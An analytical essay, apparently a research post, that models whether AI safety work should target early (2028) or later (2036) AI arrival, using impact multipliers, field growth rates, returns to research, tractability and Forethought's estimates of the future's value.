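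The direct-value model favours soon-aimed work at any of these ratios. The growth model favours it only when the ratio is above one third. It favours soon-aimed work by a factor of 2.2 with the survey's ratio of 0.75, and by 1.2 even with the cited authors' 0.4. The growth model therefore favoured later-aimed work only because the institute's researchers were more sceptical about early AI than the experts in the survey.

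Updating the ratio requires deciding whether to keep the windows' original dates. By December 2026, almost 12 of the soon window's 20 years have passed. If the dates stay the same, "soon" means the remaining eight or nine years, and "later" still means 2035 to 2085. The table uses the original dates for three forecasts from 2026, interpolates linearly between their published percentiles, and leaves the other 2015 medians unchanged.

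| Source of the probability ratio | Ratio | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | about 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Ord, in Forethought | about 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Metaculus | at least 2.3 | 35 or more | 7 or more |

The experts in the LEAP row give an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, they put a 25% chance on it happening before 2039 and 25% on after 2065. Their ratio of 0.24 is almost the same as the one from 2015, so in their case the shift towards earlier dates has only offset the years that have passed since then. Todd found that experts had underestimated recent progress, so 0.24 is more likely to be too low than too high. Lifland and colleagues' ratio is far higher. Their 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028 would alone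 give a ratio of at least 0.5 to 1.9, and the full ratio must be higher because it also counts arrivals up to 2035.

Starting the 20-year window in 2026 raises the ratios further. The LEAP experts' figure becomes about 0.7, at which the growth model favours soon-aimed work by about two to one. But "soon" would then include everything up to 2046, so people who disagree today about whether to plan for 2028 or 2036 would all be doing soon-aimed work.

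Changing only the probabilities also makes the case for early arrival look stronger than it is, because people shift their effort when forecasts change. In 2015 the median researcher thought the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon problem. Ord now believes people working on the AI transition already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, though he admits the full portfolio is hard to see. If the two problems have now received equal amounts of work, the growth model gives 1 instead of 3 at Ord's probability ratio. If the soon problem has received twice as much, it gives 0.5.

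The running example has a probability ratio of one third. With the 2015 medians, the direct-value model would give 5 and the growth model exactly 1. The 5 is not reliable, because it depends on researchers' guess that the later problem would get ten times as much work. They were thinking of a window up to 50 years longer, in a richer world, but the long-timeline world here has only eight more years. Nearsightedness should also differ less over eight years than over several decades. If it made no difference, the direct-value model would favour 2028 only if total work by 2036 were more than three times the total by 2028.

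## How does the amount of work done in each world change the multiplier?

Whether total safety work by 2036 will be more than three times the total by 2028 depends on how fast the field grows. Under logarithmic returns, one more unit of work adds c/R to the chance of success, where R is field size and c is a constant. If c is the same in both worlds, it cancels:

impact multiplier = [c / R(S)] / [c / R(L)] = R(L) / R(S)

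*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Cotton-Barratt, assumes that a problem is solved once people have spent D units of resources on it, and that spending less achieves nothing. If D could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, each doubling of total spending is about equally likely to reach D, so returns are logarithmic. People who think they know D more precisely should expect returns of a different shape.

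The fact that c cancels is useful because hardly anything is known about it. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumed that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5%, and was less confident in this figure than in any other input. Using 3% or 10% instead would greatly change the estimated value of a safety career, but would hardly affect the multiplier if both worlds start with the same risk and the same percentage applies to each.

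The ratio of field sizes follows from a growth rate. If total work grows by a fraction g each year and the two arrival dates are n years apart, then

R(L) / R(S) = (1 + g)^n

With the eight-year gap in the running example, 10% annual growth gives a multiplier of 2.1 and 25% gives 6.0. The multiplier reaches the break-even value of 3 at about 15% annual growth, since 1.15^8 is roughly 3. Shortening the gap to four years lowers the multiplier at 25% growth from 6.0 to 2.4.

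### How large the field is and how fast it grows

Hazem uses a September 2025 count, which found about 1,100 full-time workers in the field across 113 organisations. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Roughly 110 of them were at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and another 135 were at the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

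The figures for single organisations are guesses. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought it had 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. Errors like these don't affect the multiplier if they stay the same in percentage terms, because they cancel in the ratio.

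A similar count in 2022 gave 400 people, 300 of them technical. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year, though some of the increase may come from a more complete list of organisations. Technical staff grew more slowly, by about 26% a year between the two counts and 21% a year on a curve fitted to the period since 2010. Hazem also cites MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where applications were growing 1.8-fold a year but the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. Hazem has since warned that some of the post's numbers are probably wrong, but 25% is close to the growth in technical staff.

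These counts miss many people who work on safety elsewhere, and their number may be growing faster. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, based on an AI classifier's labelling of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Not all of this work is closely related to catastrophic risk. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were about control, or keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned.

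Spending has grown faster than staff. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of philanthropic funders updated on 1 November, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also covers other catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy's expected total for 2026 fell from $350 million in a mid-2026 edition to $200 million in the November one.

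Still, one entry doesn't account for all the growth. Apart from Coefficient, seven funders have figures for both years, and they expect their combined giving to rise from $157 million to $436 million. That pace can't last, since after eight more years they would be giving away about $1.5 trillion a year. Their giving is also growing much faster than the number of researchers, so they may have to hold much of the new money until there are people to hire, or spend it on computing power instead.

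Government and company spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million, but companies and philanthropists contribute to it too. AI companies' largest contribution may be computing power ("compute"), and safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives an assumed 5% of its compute to safety while its total compute doubles every six months. The amount going to safety then quadruples every year without any change in the company's priorities.

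Headcount gives the most usable growth rates:

| Yearly growth | Basis | Multiplier if total work grows at this rate for eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Break-even in the running example | 3 |
| 21% | Technical staff, fitted to 2010–2025 | 4.6 |
| 25% | Researchers at work, from MATS, in Hazem | 6.0 |
| 40% | All staff, 2022 to 2025 | 14.8 |

All three measured rates are above break-even, but they are growth rates for headcount, and the formula uses the growth rate of all the work done so far. The two rates are the same only if headcount has grown steadily for a long time. When hiring slows, total work keeps growing quickly for years, because most of the staff are recent arrivals and the work done before they joined is small compared with what they do each year.

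Suppose headcount has been growing by 25% a year and keeps growing at that rate, from 1,100 in 2025 to about 2,150 in 2028. By then the field will have done about 9,600 researcher-years of work, which is less than five years' work at its 2028 size. If headcount then stayed at 2,150, the field would do another 17,200 researcher-years by 2036.

| Headcount after 2028 | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Halves at once, then stays level | 1.9 |
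| Stays level | 2.8 |
| Grows by 10% a year | 3.7 |
| Grows by 25% a year | 6.0 |

After such fast growth, headcount would need to grow only about 3% a year from 2028 for the multiplier to reach 3. The neglectedness argument therefore still holds if hiring slows sharply, though not if it collapses.

### The 2022 exchange about penalties per decade

In September 2022, two people put numbers on neglectedness in comments on a post by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher about a year into a faculty job at Cambridge. The post was a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, which explained why Krueger had chosen academia over industry. Many people told him that short timelines made academia a poor choice. He replied that they should consider tractability and neglectedness as well as probability. He thought it plausible that "we are just screwed on short timelines", which would make somewhat later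 arrival more tractable. Later arrival might also be less neglected, since so many people were already planning for early arrival.

One commenter thought neglectedness instead favored work aimed at early arrival. If the community kept growing at its current pace, a world where AI arrived in 20 years might see almost 1,000 times as much total work as one where it arrived in five. The commenter's more moderate overall guess was that the impact of work falls by a factor of 10 for each decade AI's arrival is delayed, combining a 20-fold loss from lower neglectedness with a twofold gain from greater tractability. A second commenter, who linked to Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper, would have guessed a factor of 3 to 5 per decade but didn't think 10 was crazy.

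| Estimate | Equivalent yearly growth | Multiplier over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold over 15 years | 58% | 40 |
| 20-fold per decade (neglectedness alone) | 35% | 11 |
| 10-fold per decade (after tractability) | 26% | 6.3 |
| 5-fold per decade | 17% | 3.6 |
| 3-fold per decade | 12% | 2.4 |

The first commenter's numbers are consistent only if growth slows down. A 1,000-fold increase over 15 years is a 100-fold increase per decade, but the final guess uses a 20-fold increase per decade. It was reasonable to expect some slowdown, and the 20-fold figure implies growth of 35% a year, which is between the growth since then in technical staff (26%) and in all staff (40%).

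The running example breaks even at a penalty of about 4 per decade, so the first commenter should aim at 2028. The second commenter's range does not settle the choice.

Krueger is right about crowding, but it has a limited effect in a fast-growing field. In the extreme case, everyone aims at 2028 until 2028, and none of that work helps in 2036. At 25% annual growth, the total work done by 2036 is six times the total by 2028, so after discarding everything done before 2028, the later problem still gets five times as much work as the earlier one. The multiplier falls from 6 to 5. This crowding raises the growth rate needed to break even from about 15% to about 19%. At 10% growth, however, it cuts the multiplier from 2.1 to 1.1, so crowding could be decisive if the field grew slowly.

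His other point, that short timelines may be hopeless, is about the chance of success rather than the amount of work. The first commenter replied that hopelessness would outweigh neglectedness only if someone knew almost exactly how much work was needed, or thought the chance of success was far below 1%. Whether that is right depends on how the returns to work change as more of it is done.

### When the later field's size is uncertain

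Nobody knows how large the field will be in 2036, so the calculation should use the average of 1/R, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. Suppose the field's size is 1 in 2028 and is equally likely to be 2 or 10 in 2036. The average size in 2036 is 6, but the average of 1/R is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3, so the multiplier is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, instead of 6.

Uncertainty about growth rates has the same effect. If total work is equally likely to grow by 10% or by 40% a year, the two possible ratios are 2.1 and 14.8, and the correct multiplier is 3.7. Using the midpoint of 25% would give 6.

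The average of 1/R depends mostly on the small values of R, so the risk of a collapse in the field is especially important. Suppose the ratio will be 6 unless the field shrinks so much after 2028 that it is only 1.5. If the chance of that is one in three, the multiplier falls to the break-even value of 3. One in three seems high, since a ratio of 1.5 would require the field to lose almost three quarters of its staff in 2028. But a collapse is not a remote possibility, because so much of the money comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounted for about 70% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to be the second-largest funder in 2026, holds a large stake in a single AI company.

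Uncertainty about the field's size today matters much less. If the true number of safety researchers in 2025 was twice the published count, and stays twice as high, both field sizes double and their ratio doesn't change. Uncertainty that affects only the years before 2028 raises the multiplier, because it raises the average of 1/R for the short-timeline world. But this uncertainty is more limited, since much of the work that will exist by 2028 is already done.

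### Work done by AI

Field size includes work done by AI systems, and counting that work could shrink the ratio considerably. Suppose again that humans do 1 unit of work by 2028 and 6 units by 2036. If AI systems add 1.5 equally useful units in each case, the totals become 2.5 and 7.5, and the multiplier falls from 6 to the break-even value of 3. An extra unit of human work loses 60% of its value in the short-timeline world but only 20% in the long-timeline one.

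This effect would require a great deal of AI work. With 9,600 researcher-years of human work by 2028, 1.5 units is 14,400 researcher-years. To add that much in one year, a field of 2,150 people would have to work almost eight times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI currently makes AI progress in general 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic. If safety researchers everywhere got the same speed-up for one year, they would add about 1,500 researcher-years. Adding that amount in both worlds would lower the multiplier only to 5.3.

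Much larger speed-ups are possible shortly before transformative AI arrives. In Gan's scenario, 18 months pass between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts, and by the end of that period the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast. Gan estimates that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on assumed levels of risk, but they show how a few months of research by AI could matter as much as years of human work.

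The burst could also be about the same size in both worlds, because it depends on how capable AI is and not on the calendar year. In Gan's model, how fast a company learns about safety depends on the share of its compute it uses for safety, not the amount. A company using 5% would learn equally fast in 2028 and 2036, even if it had far more compute in 2036 and could run far more AI researchers. That would make sense if experiments on larger models need proportionately more compute. If the amount of compute did matter, and AI added 1.5 units of work by 2028 and 9 by 2036, the multiplier would stay at 6.

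So far the calculation has treated human and AI work as interchangeable, which is probably right for some projects. A researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models has worried that much of this work should wait until AI can speed it up, since future AI seems well suited to it and people may not strictly need it to use the first such systems safely. Such work loses most of its value if AI can repeat it quickly in the last months before transformative AI arrives.

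Other human work makes the AI's research more productive. People have to decide which questions are worth asking and develop ways to check the answers, and they need enough training to notice when an answer is wrong. If doubling this groundwork doubles what the AI researchers achieve, total work is H × A, where H is the human groundwork and A is the amount of AI labour. Under logarithmic returns,

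chance of success = constant + c × ln(H × A) = constant + c × ln(H) + c × ln(A)

One more unit of groundwork is worth c/H no matter how much AI labour there is, so the multiplier stays at 6. For a project that gets half its value in each of these ways, the multiplier is about 4.7.

Timing is another reason AI work can't fully replace human work. Gan's model spreads the danger over the whole period of rapid progress, so knowledge that exists at the start protects against more of it than knowledge gained near the end. Human research finished before 2028 would be available from the first day, while much of the AI's research would arrive after part of the danger had passed.

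There is still little direct evidence on how well AI does safety research without help, but two of the works cited here show how people use it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked all the output. Hazem used Claude to find sources and help with the writing, and the post misreported a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. The error stayed up for nearly six weeks, until a member of the group pointed it out. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but in both of them AI did much of the work and the reliability of the result depended on people checking it.

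The distinction matters more when the size of the later field is uncertain. Suppose human work by 2036 is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times the amount done by 2028, and AI adds 1.5 times the 2028 amount in either world. For research that AI could repeat, the multiplier is 2.1, which favours aiming at 2036. For groundwork that makes AI research more productive, it is 3.3, which slightly favours 2028.

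## How much depends on the shape of returns to safety work?

If the safety field has done six times as much work by 2036 as by 2028, the impact multiplier is 6 only when returns are logarithmic. If an extra researcher achieved as much in a large field as in a small one, the multiplier would be 1, however few people had worked on safety by 2028. The forum question *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* notes that the argument for aiming early fails if returns don't diminish. In the running example, returns have to diminish fairly quickly for the multiplier to reach the break-even value of 3.

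### Logarithmic returns from ignorance

The argument for logarithmic returns in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* applies to problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with anything they have already solved, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. A rough test of whether we are ignorant enough about a problem's difficulty for the argument to apply is that we should give no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% probability.

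The simplest distribution that passes this test gives every power of ten the same probability, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. With R units of total work,

chance of success = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

marginal impact = 1 / (R × ln(y/x))

Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years, with a 25% probability for each tenfold range. The 9,600 researcher-years of work projected for 2028 would then give about a 25% chance of success, and another 100 researcher-years would add 0.11 percentage points. Six times as much work in 2036 would give a 44% chance, and another 100 researcher-years would add only 0.019 percentage points. The sixfold ratio between these gains stays the same once we learn that nobody has solved the problem yet, because that rules out the lowest difficulties and raises the probability of all the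 others by the same proportion.

If people don't know the scale of the problem, the essay suggests a steeper curve. This is a power law, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds R might fall as R^−0.5, for example. More of the probability then lies just above the work already done, marginal impact falls as R^−1.5, and the multiplier is 14.7. This curve is probably too steep for AI safety, because it implies a real chance of a complete solution at any moment, and most researchers would say they aren't that close.

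AI safety is also made up of many problems. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field can have logarithmic returns too. Suppose its problems are spread evenly across powers of ten in difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Solving all the problems at one level of difficulty then takes about ten times as much work as solving those at the level below, and brings the same benefit. The argument doesn't work if one discovery matters far more than all the others, as it might if safety depended on a single method of controlling AI. In that case the field behaves like one problem of unknown difficulty.

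Some evidence from science supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar trend. Logarithmic returns would produce both results, though the trend in drug approvals may have other causes.

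### Faster and slower declines

A more general rule lets marginal impact fall as R^−η, where the exponent η (eta) measures how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1. The multiplier becomes

impact multiplier = (R(L) / R(S))^η

With a field-size ratio of 6, it reaches 3 when η is about 0.61.

| Case | η | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Returns don't diminish | 0 | 1 |
| 100 problems tackled in parallel, most of them solved | 0.49 | 2.4 |
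| Young scientific fields | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Break-even in the running example | 0.61 | 3 |
| 100 problems tackled in parallel, fewer of them solved | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| 200 problems tackled in parallel | 0.93 | 5.3 |
| Logarithmic returns | 1 | 6 |
| Power law of difficulty, as above | 1.5 | 14.7 |

The rows on parallel problems come from simple models in *Areas of endeavour*. Each problem is 5% harder than the one before, all are equally valuable, and researchers divide their time equally among those still unsolved. With 100 problems, raising total work from 200 to 1,000 units cuts marginal impact to about a quarter, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it to a fifth. Raising total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts marginal impact by a factor of only 1.4. Marginal impact falls slowly near the end because people can concentrate on the few problems left. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens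 much in practice, since research usually raises more questions than it answers.

The figure for young fields is a bigger problem for the case for aiming early. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared a field's number of first-rate contributors with its total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew as the square root of the total, which implies an η of 0.5. AI safety may well count as new, since most of its staff are recent arrivals. If it stays new until 2036, the multiplier is 2.4 and work should aim at the long-timeline world. If returns become logarithmic once total work has tripled, the multiplier is √3 × 2, or about 3.5. However, the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

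η can also be estimated from the available projects. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that people take the most effective projects first, and that the amount of work available at effectiveness x or better is proportional to x^−α. After people have done R units of work, the next project's effectiveness is proportional to R^(−1/α), so η equals 1/α. Break-even requires an α below about 1.63, which means that if funders doubled the minimum effectiveness they required, at least about a third of the available work would still qualify.

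The η needed for break-even depends on how much the field grows. At a field-size ratio of 14.8, which 40% annual growth would produce, an η of 0.41 is enough. At 2.8, the ratio if headcount stays level after 2028, η has to be 1.07, so even logarithmic returns fall slightly short of break-even. If the later field is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times as large as the earlier one, η has to be about 0.89.

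Uncertainty about the future size of the field can limit the multiplier, however steeply returns diminish. In an example from a reply to the same forum question, there is a 50% chance that the field will be 10,000 times as large as today when AI arrives late, and a 50% chance that it will be about the same size as today. Extra work would achieve almost nothing in the huge field but as much as it does today in the small one, so its expected impact falls by half. The multiplier is therefore 2, and a higher η couldn't raise it further.

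### Returns that increase before they diminish

People should expect logarithmic returns when they know very little about a problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where people knew more. Nobody had worked on one when the disease appeared, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced and distributed a vaccine for billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

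Problems like this have an S-shaped curve. Early work barely changes the chance of success, work in the middle changes it a lot, and late work again changes it little. A convenient version makes the odds of success rise as a power k of total work:

Q / (1 − Q) = (R / R₅₀)^k

Here Q is the baseline success probability, the chance that a world goes well without the extra unit of work, and R₅₀ is the amount of work that gives an even chance. If k is 1, doubling the work doubles the odds; if k is 2, it quadruples them. Differentiating gives

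marginal impact = k × Q(1 − Q) / R

If k is 1 or less, returns diminish from the start. If k is above 1, returns increase until Q reaches (k − 1)/(2k), which is 25% when k is 2 and always less than 50%.

This curve contains logarithmic returns as a special case. At any point on it,

η = 1 − k(1 − 2Q)

so η is exactly 1 when success and failure are equally likely. It is lower when success is unlikely and higher when success is likely. An extra researcher therefore loses less by joining a larger field when the problem is far from solved.

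### Opposite advice from the same formula

If k is the same in both worlds, the multiplier is

R(L)/R(S) × Q(S)(1 − Q(S)) / [Q(L)(1 − Q(L))]

Two seemingly unrelated arguments follow from this formula. One, which Delaney calls "firefighting", is that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually soon, so people trying to prevent catastrophe should prepare for early arrival. For example, an optimist might give a 70% chance of success if AI arrives in 2028 and 95% if it arrives in 2036. The 2028 scenario has a quarter of the probability but two-thirds of the risk. The multiplier is 6 × 0.21 / 0.0475, or about 27.

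Delaney's opposing argument is "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming that the card you need will come. Someone who expects catastrophe should concentrate on the worlds where survival is possible, which are mostly those where AI comes late. A pessimist might give a 2% chance of success if AI arrives in 2028 and 30% if it arrives in 2036. The later date then accounts for 98% of the total chance of success, and the multiplier is 6 × 0.0196 / 0.21, or about 0.6, so this pessimist should aim at 2036 even if the two dates were equally likely.

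The following multipliers all use a field-size ratio of 6:

| Success probability in 2028 | 30% in 2036 | 50% in 2036 | 80% in 2036 | 95% in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 32 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 27 |

If success in 2036 has a 50% chance, the multiplier reaches 3 when success in 2028 has about a 15% chance. A 50% chance in 2036 is the least favorable case for aiming at 2028, because Q(1 − Q) is largest at 50%. So anyone who puts the chance of success in 2028 between 15% and 85% should aim at 2028, whatever they expect in 2036. With a field-size ratio of 3.3 instead of 6, that range would shrink to between 34% and 66%.

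The optimist's multiplier of 27 is very sensitive to the small risk left in 2036. If the chance of success in 2036 were 90% instead of 95%, the multiplier would be 14, and at 99% it would be 127. All three are well above 3, so the optimist's decision is the same in each case. The pessimist would have to raise the early chance of success from 2% to about 12% to change their decision, which is a large revision but within the range of ordinary disagreement about AI risk.

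*Success without dignity* argues for a revision of that kind. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, that humanity isn't "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", meaning the flat early part of an S-shaped curve like this one. It holds that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows and has no surprising new ideas. It concludes that events could go many ways and that extra effort is most valuable when that is so. But "nontrivial" is too vague to settle the choice of date. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% for AI arriving in 2036, a 5% chance for early arrival gives a multiplier of 1.1, and a 30% chance gives 5.

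### How different tractability can be in the two worlds

The factor k × Q(1 − Q) measures tractability, or how much a given percentage increase in work adds to the chance of success. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* tries to limit how much this factor can vary between problems. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If a problem were ten times less tractable, it would take about a thousand times the resources to get the same 10% chance. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve it. Most problems worth considering should fall between these extremes, unless they are impossible, nobody has a plan of attack, or returns are far from logarithmic.

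The pessimist's figures make safety eleven times less tractable in 2028 than in 2036, which is a big difference for only eight years. A much smaller difference would change the answer in the running example. If safety is half as tractable in the short-timeline world, the multiplier falls from 6 to 3. One commenter guessed in 2022 that tractability doubles every decade, which over eight years would lower the multiplier to 3.4.

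Success might be more likely if AI arrives late. Forethought expects that there would be more safety work, more years of general scientific progress, and a slower "takeoff", meaning that AI improves less abruptly once it can do AI research. A slower takeoff would help developers use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor and constrain stronger ones. But today's systems gain a deep understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train safely. A later type of AI might lack that advantage.

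More safety work moves the later world along the S-shaped curve, while a slower takeoff or a safer type of AI shifts the curve by changing how much work is needed. For example, if k is 1, six times as much work raises the odds of success only sixfold. The pessimist's odds rise 21-fold, so the remaining factor of 3.5 must come from the problem getting easier.

A better chance of success can raise or lower tractability. If the chance rises from 2% to 30%, a given percentage increase in work achieves more than before, but if the chance rises from 70% to 95%, the same increase achieves less because little risk remains to remove. Forethought makes the related point that if risk is lower on longer timelines, there is less of it to prevent.

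Tractability can also change for some kinds of work and not others. Many safety researchers now work at leading AI companies or have close ties to them, and Forethought expects their influence to weaken if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead. That makes technical research inside a company more tractable if AI comes soon. Delaney notes that the Trump administration may be unusually unreceptive to AI safety regulation, in which case lobbying in Washington would be more tractable under a later president. So a company researcher and a lobbyist could have good reasons to focus on different AI arrival dates even if they agree on every probability.

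### How much confidence pessimism requires

A log-normal distribution of difficulty can represent any degree of confidence, so it is a good test of the 2022 commenter's view that increasing returns require overconfidence or near-hopelessness. The logarithm of the difficulty D follows a bell curve, so moving one standard deviation multiplies or divides D by a fixed factor. If s is the standard deviation of ln D, returns increase only while total work is more than s standard deviations below the median difficulty.

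The table assumes that the two worlds differ only in the amount of work done, with six times as much by 2036 as by 2028. The last three columns show how low the chance of success in 2028 must be for each result.

| One standard deviation | Probability of the likeliest tenfold range | Returns increasing in 2028 | Multiplier below 1 | Multiplier below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 68% | below 12% | below 2.7% | below 11% |
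| Factor of 10 | 38% | below 1.1% | below 0.4% | below 10% |
| Factor of 20 | 30% | below 0.1% | below 0.05% | below 7% |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | almost never | almost never | below 2.4% |

The commenter was right about increasing returns. Someone who only just passes the 30% test for ignorance (the third row) should expect increasing returns only if the chance of early success is about one in a thousand or less. The multiplier falls below 1 only under similarly extreme pessimism.

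But late-aimed work can be the better choice even if returns diminish. They only have to diminish too slowly to make up for the 3-to-1 odds against early arrival, which happens whenever the chance of success in 2028 is below about 7%. A pessimist can therefore be very unsure how hard the problem is and still be right to aim at 2036. For example, with the spread in the third row and a 2% chance in 2028, the multiplier is 2.1.

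This more uncertain pessimist would expect only a 7% chance of success in 2036, though, not 30%. If only the amount of work changes, going from 2% to 30% requires a spread of about a factor of 3, which puts roughly two-thirds of the probability in a single tenfold range of difficulty. The optimist's increase from 70% to 95% also requires a lot of confidence, with about half the probability in one such range. Anyone who holds either pair of estimates must be fairly sure how much work is needed or think that the problem itself will get easier.

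*How hard a problem is alignment* considers the possibility that making AI follow its developers' intentions is a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. That is more than 100 times what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Suppose the median estimate of the cost is $200 billion, and total spending reaches $6 billion by 2028 and $36 billion by 2036. The multiplier is then 0.2 if one standard deviation is a factor of 3, 2.5 if it is a factor of 10, and 4.8 if it is a factor of 100. Two people who agree on the median cost could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one is more certain of it than the other.

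The post also covers the possibility that alignment is impossible. This lowers the chance of success at every date, but it doesn't count against aiming early. The value of working on a problem that may be unsolvable is the chance that it's solvable times the value of working on it if it were known to be solvable. That chance is the same in both worlds, so it cancels out of the multiplier.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that no amount of work can solve alignment. If it is solvable, the chance of success is 20% in 2028 and 60% in 2036. Extra work matters only if the problem is solvable, so the formula should use these figures, which give a multiplier of 4 and favour 2028. Using the overall chances of success, 2% and 6%, would give a multiplier of 2.1 and wrongly favour 2036.

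## Is preventing an AI takeover worth the same in every world?

The calculations so far have assumed that a good outcome is worth the same in 2028 as in 2036. But the future that follows might be better in one case than in the other. If it would be better when AI arrives late, removing a percentage point of takeover risk from the long-timeline world is worth more, and the break-even multiplier rises. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill tried to estimate this effect in Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, which they describe as rough research.

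### Two kinds of impact

Work on AI can make a takeover less likely. It can also make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups or by helping people reason well about public questions. Taylor and MacAskill call these takeover impact and trajectory impact:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover

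They measure value on a scale where 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. Suppose there is a 60% chance of avoiding takeover, and the future is worth 0.20 if takeover is avoided. A project that raises the chance to 62% has a takeover impact of 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.004. If the project also raises the value of a future without takeover to 0.21, it has a trajectory impact of 0.62 × 0.01, or 0.0062.

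Preventing an AI takeover therefore achieves little unless other people also stop a dictator from ruling the world for good. Preventing a coup likewise achieves nothing unless other people prevent an AI takeover.

Some projects might reduce the risk of takeover but also lower the value of the future. For example, a method for making AI obey its developers would make takeover less likely, but it might also help a small group seize power. If the project above raised the chance of avoiding takeover to 62% but lowered the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.197, it would lose almost half its benefit.

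### Estimating the value of the future

The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely build transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. By 2035, society will have had most of a decade to get used to AI, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

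To estimate the value of the future in each case, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of it comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that four things have to go right first:

- Fewer than 20 people must not end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Humanity must avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and wars between great powers.
- Enough of the people with power must have values that would lead them somewhere good after careful reflection.
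- Those people must actually reflect well, and must manage to strike bargains with people whose values differ from theirs.

Each probability assumes that no AI takeover has happened and the earlier steps have gone well, so multiplying the four gives the chance that everything goes right. Even then, a near-best future might not follow. The authors had no strong view on how the chance that it does varies with the date, so they set that chance to 1.

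| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
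| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

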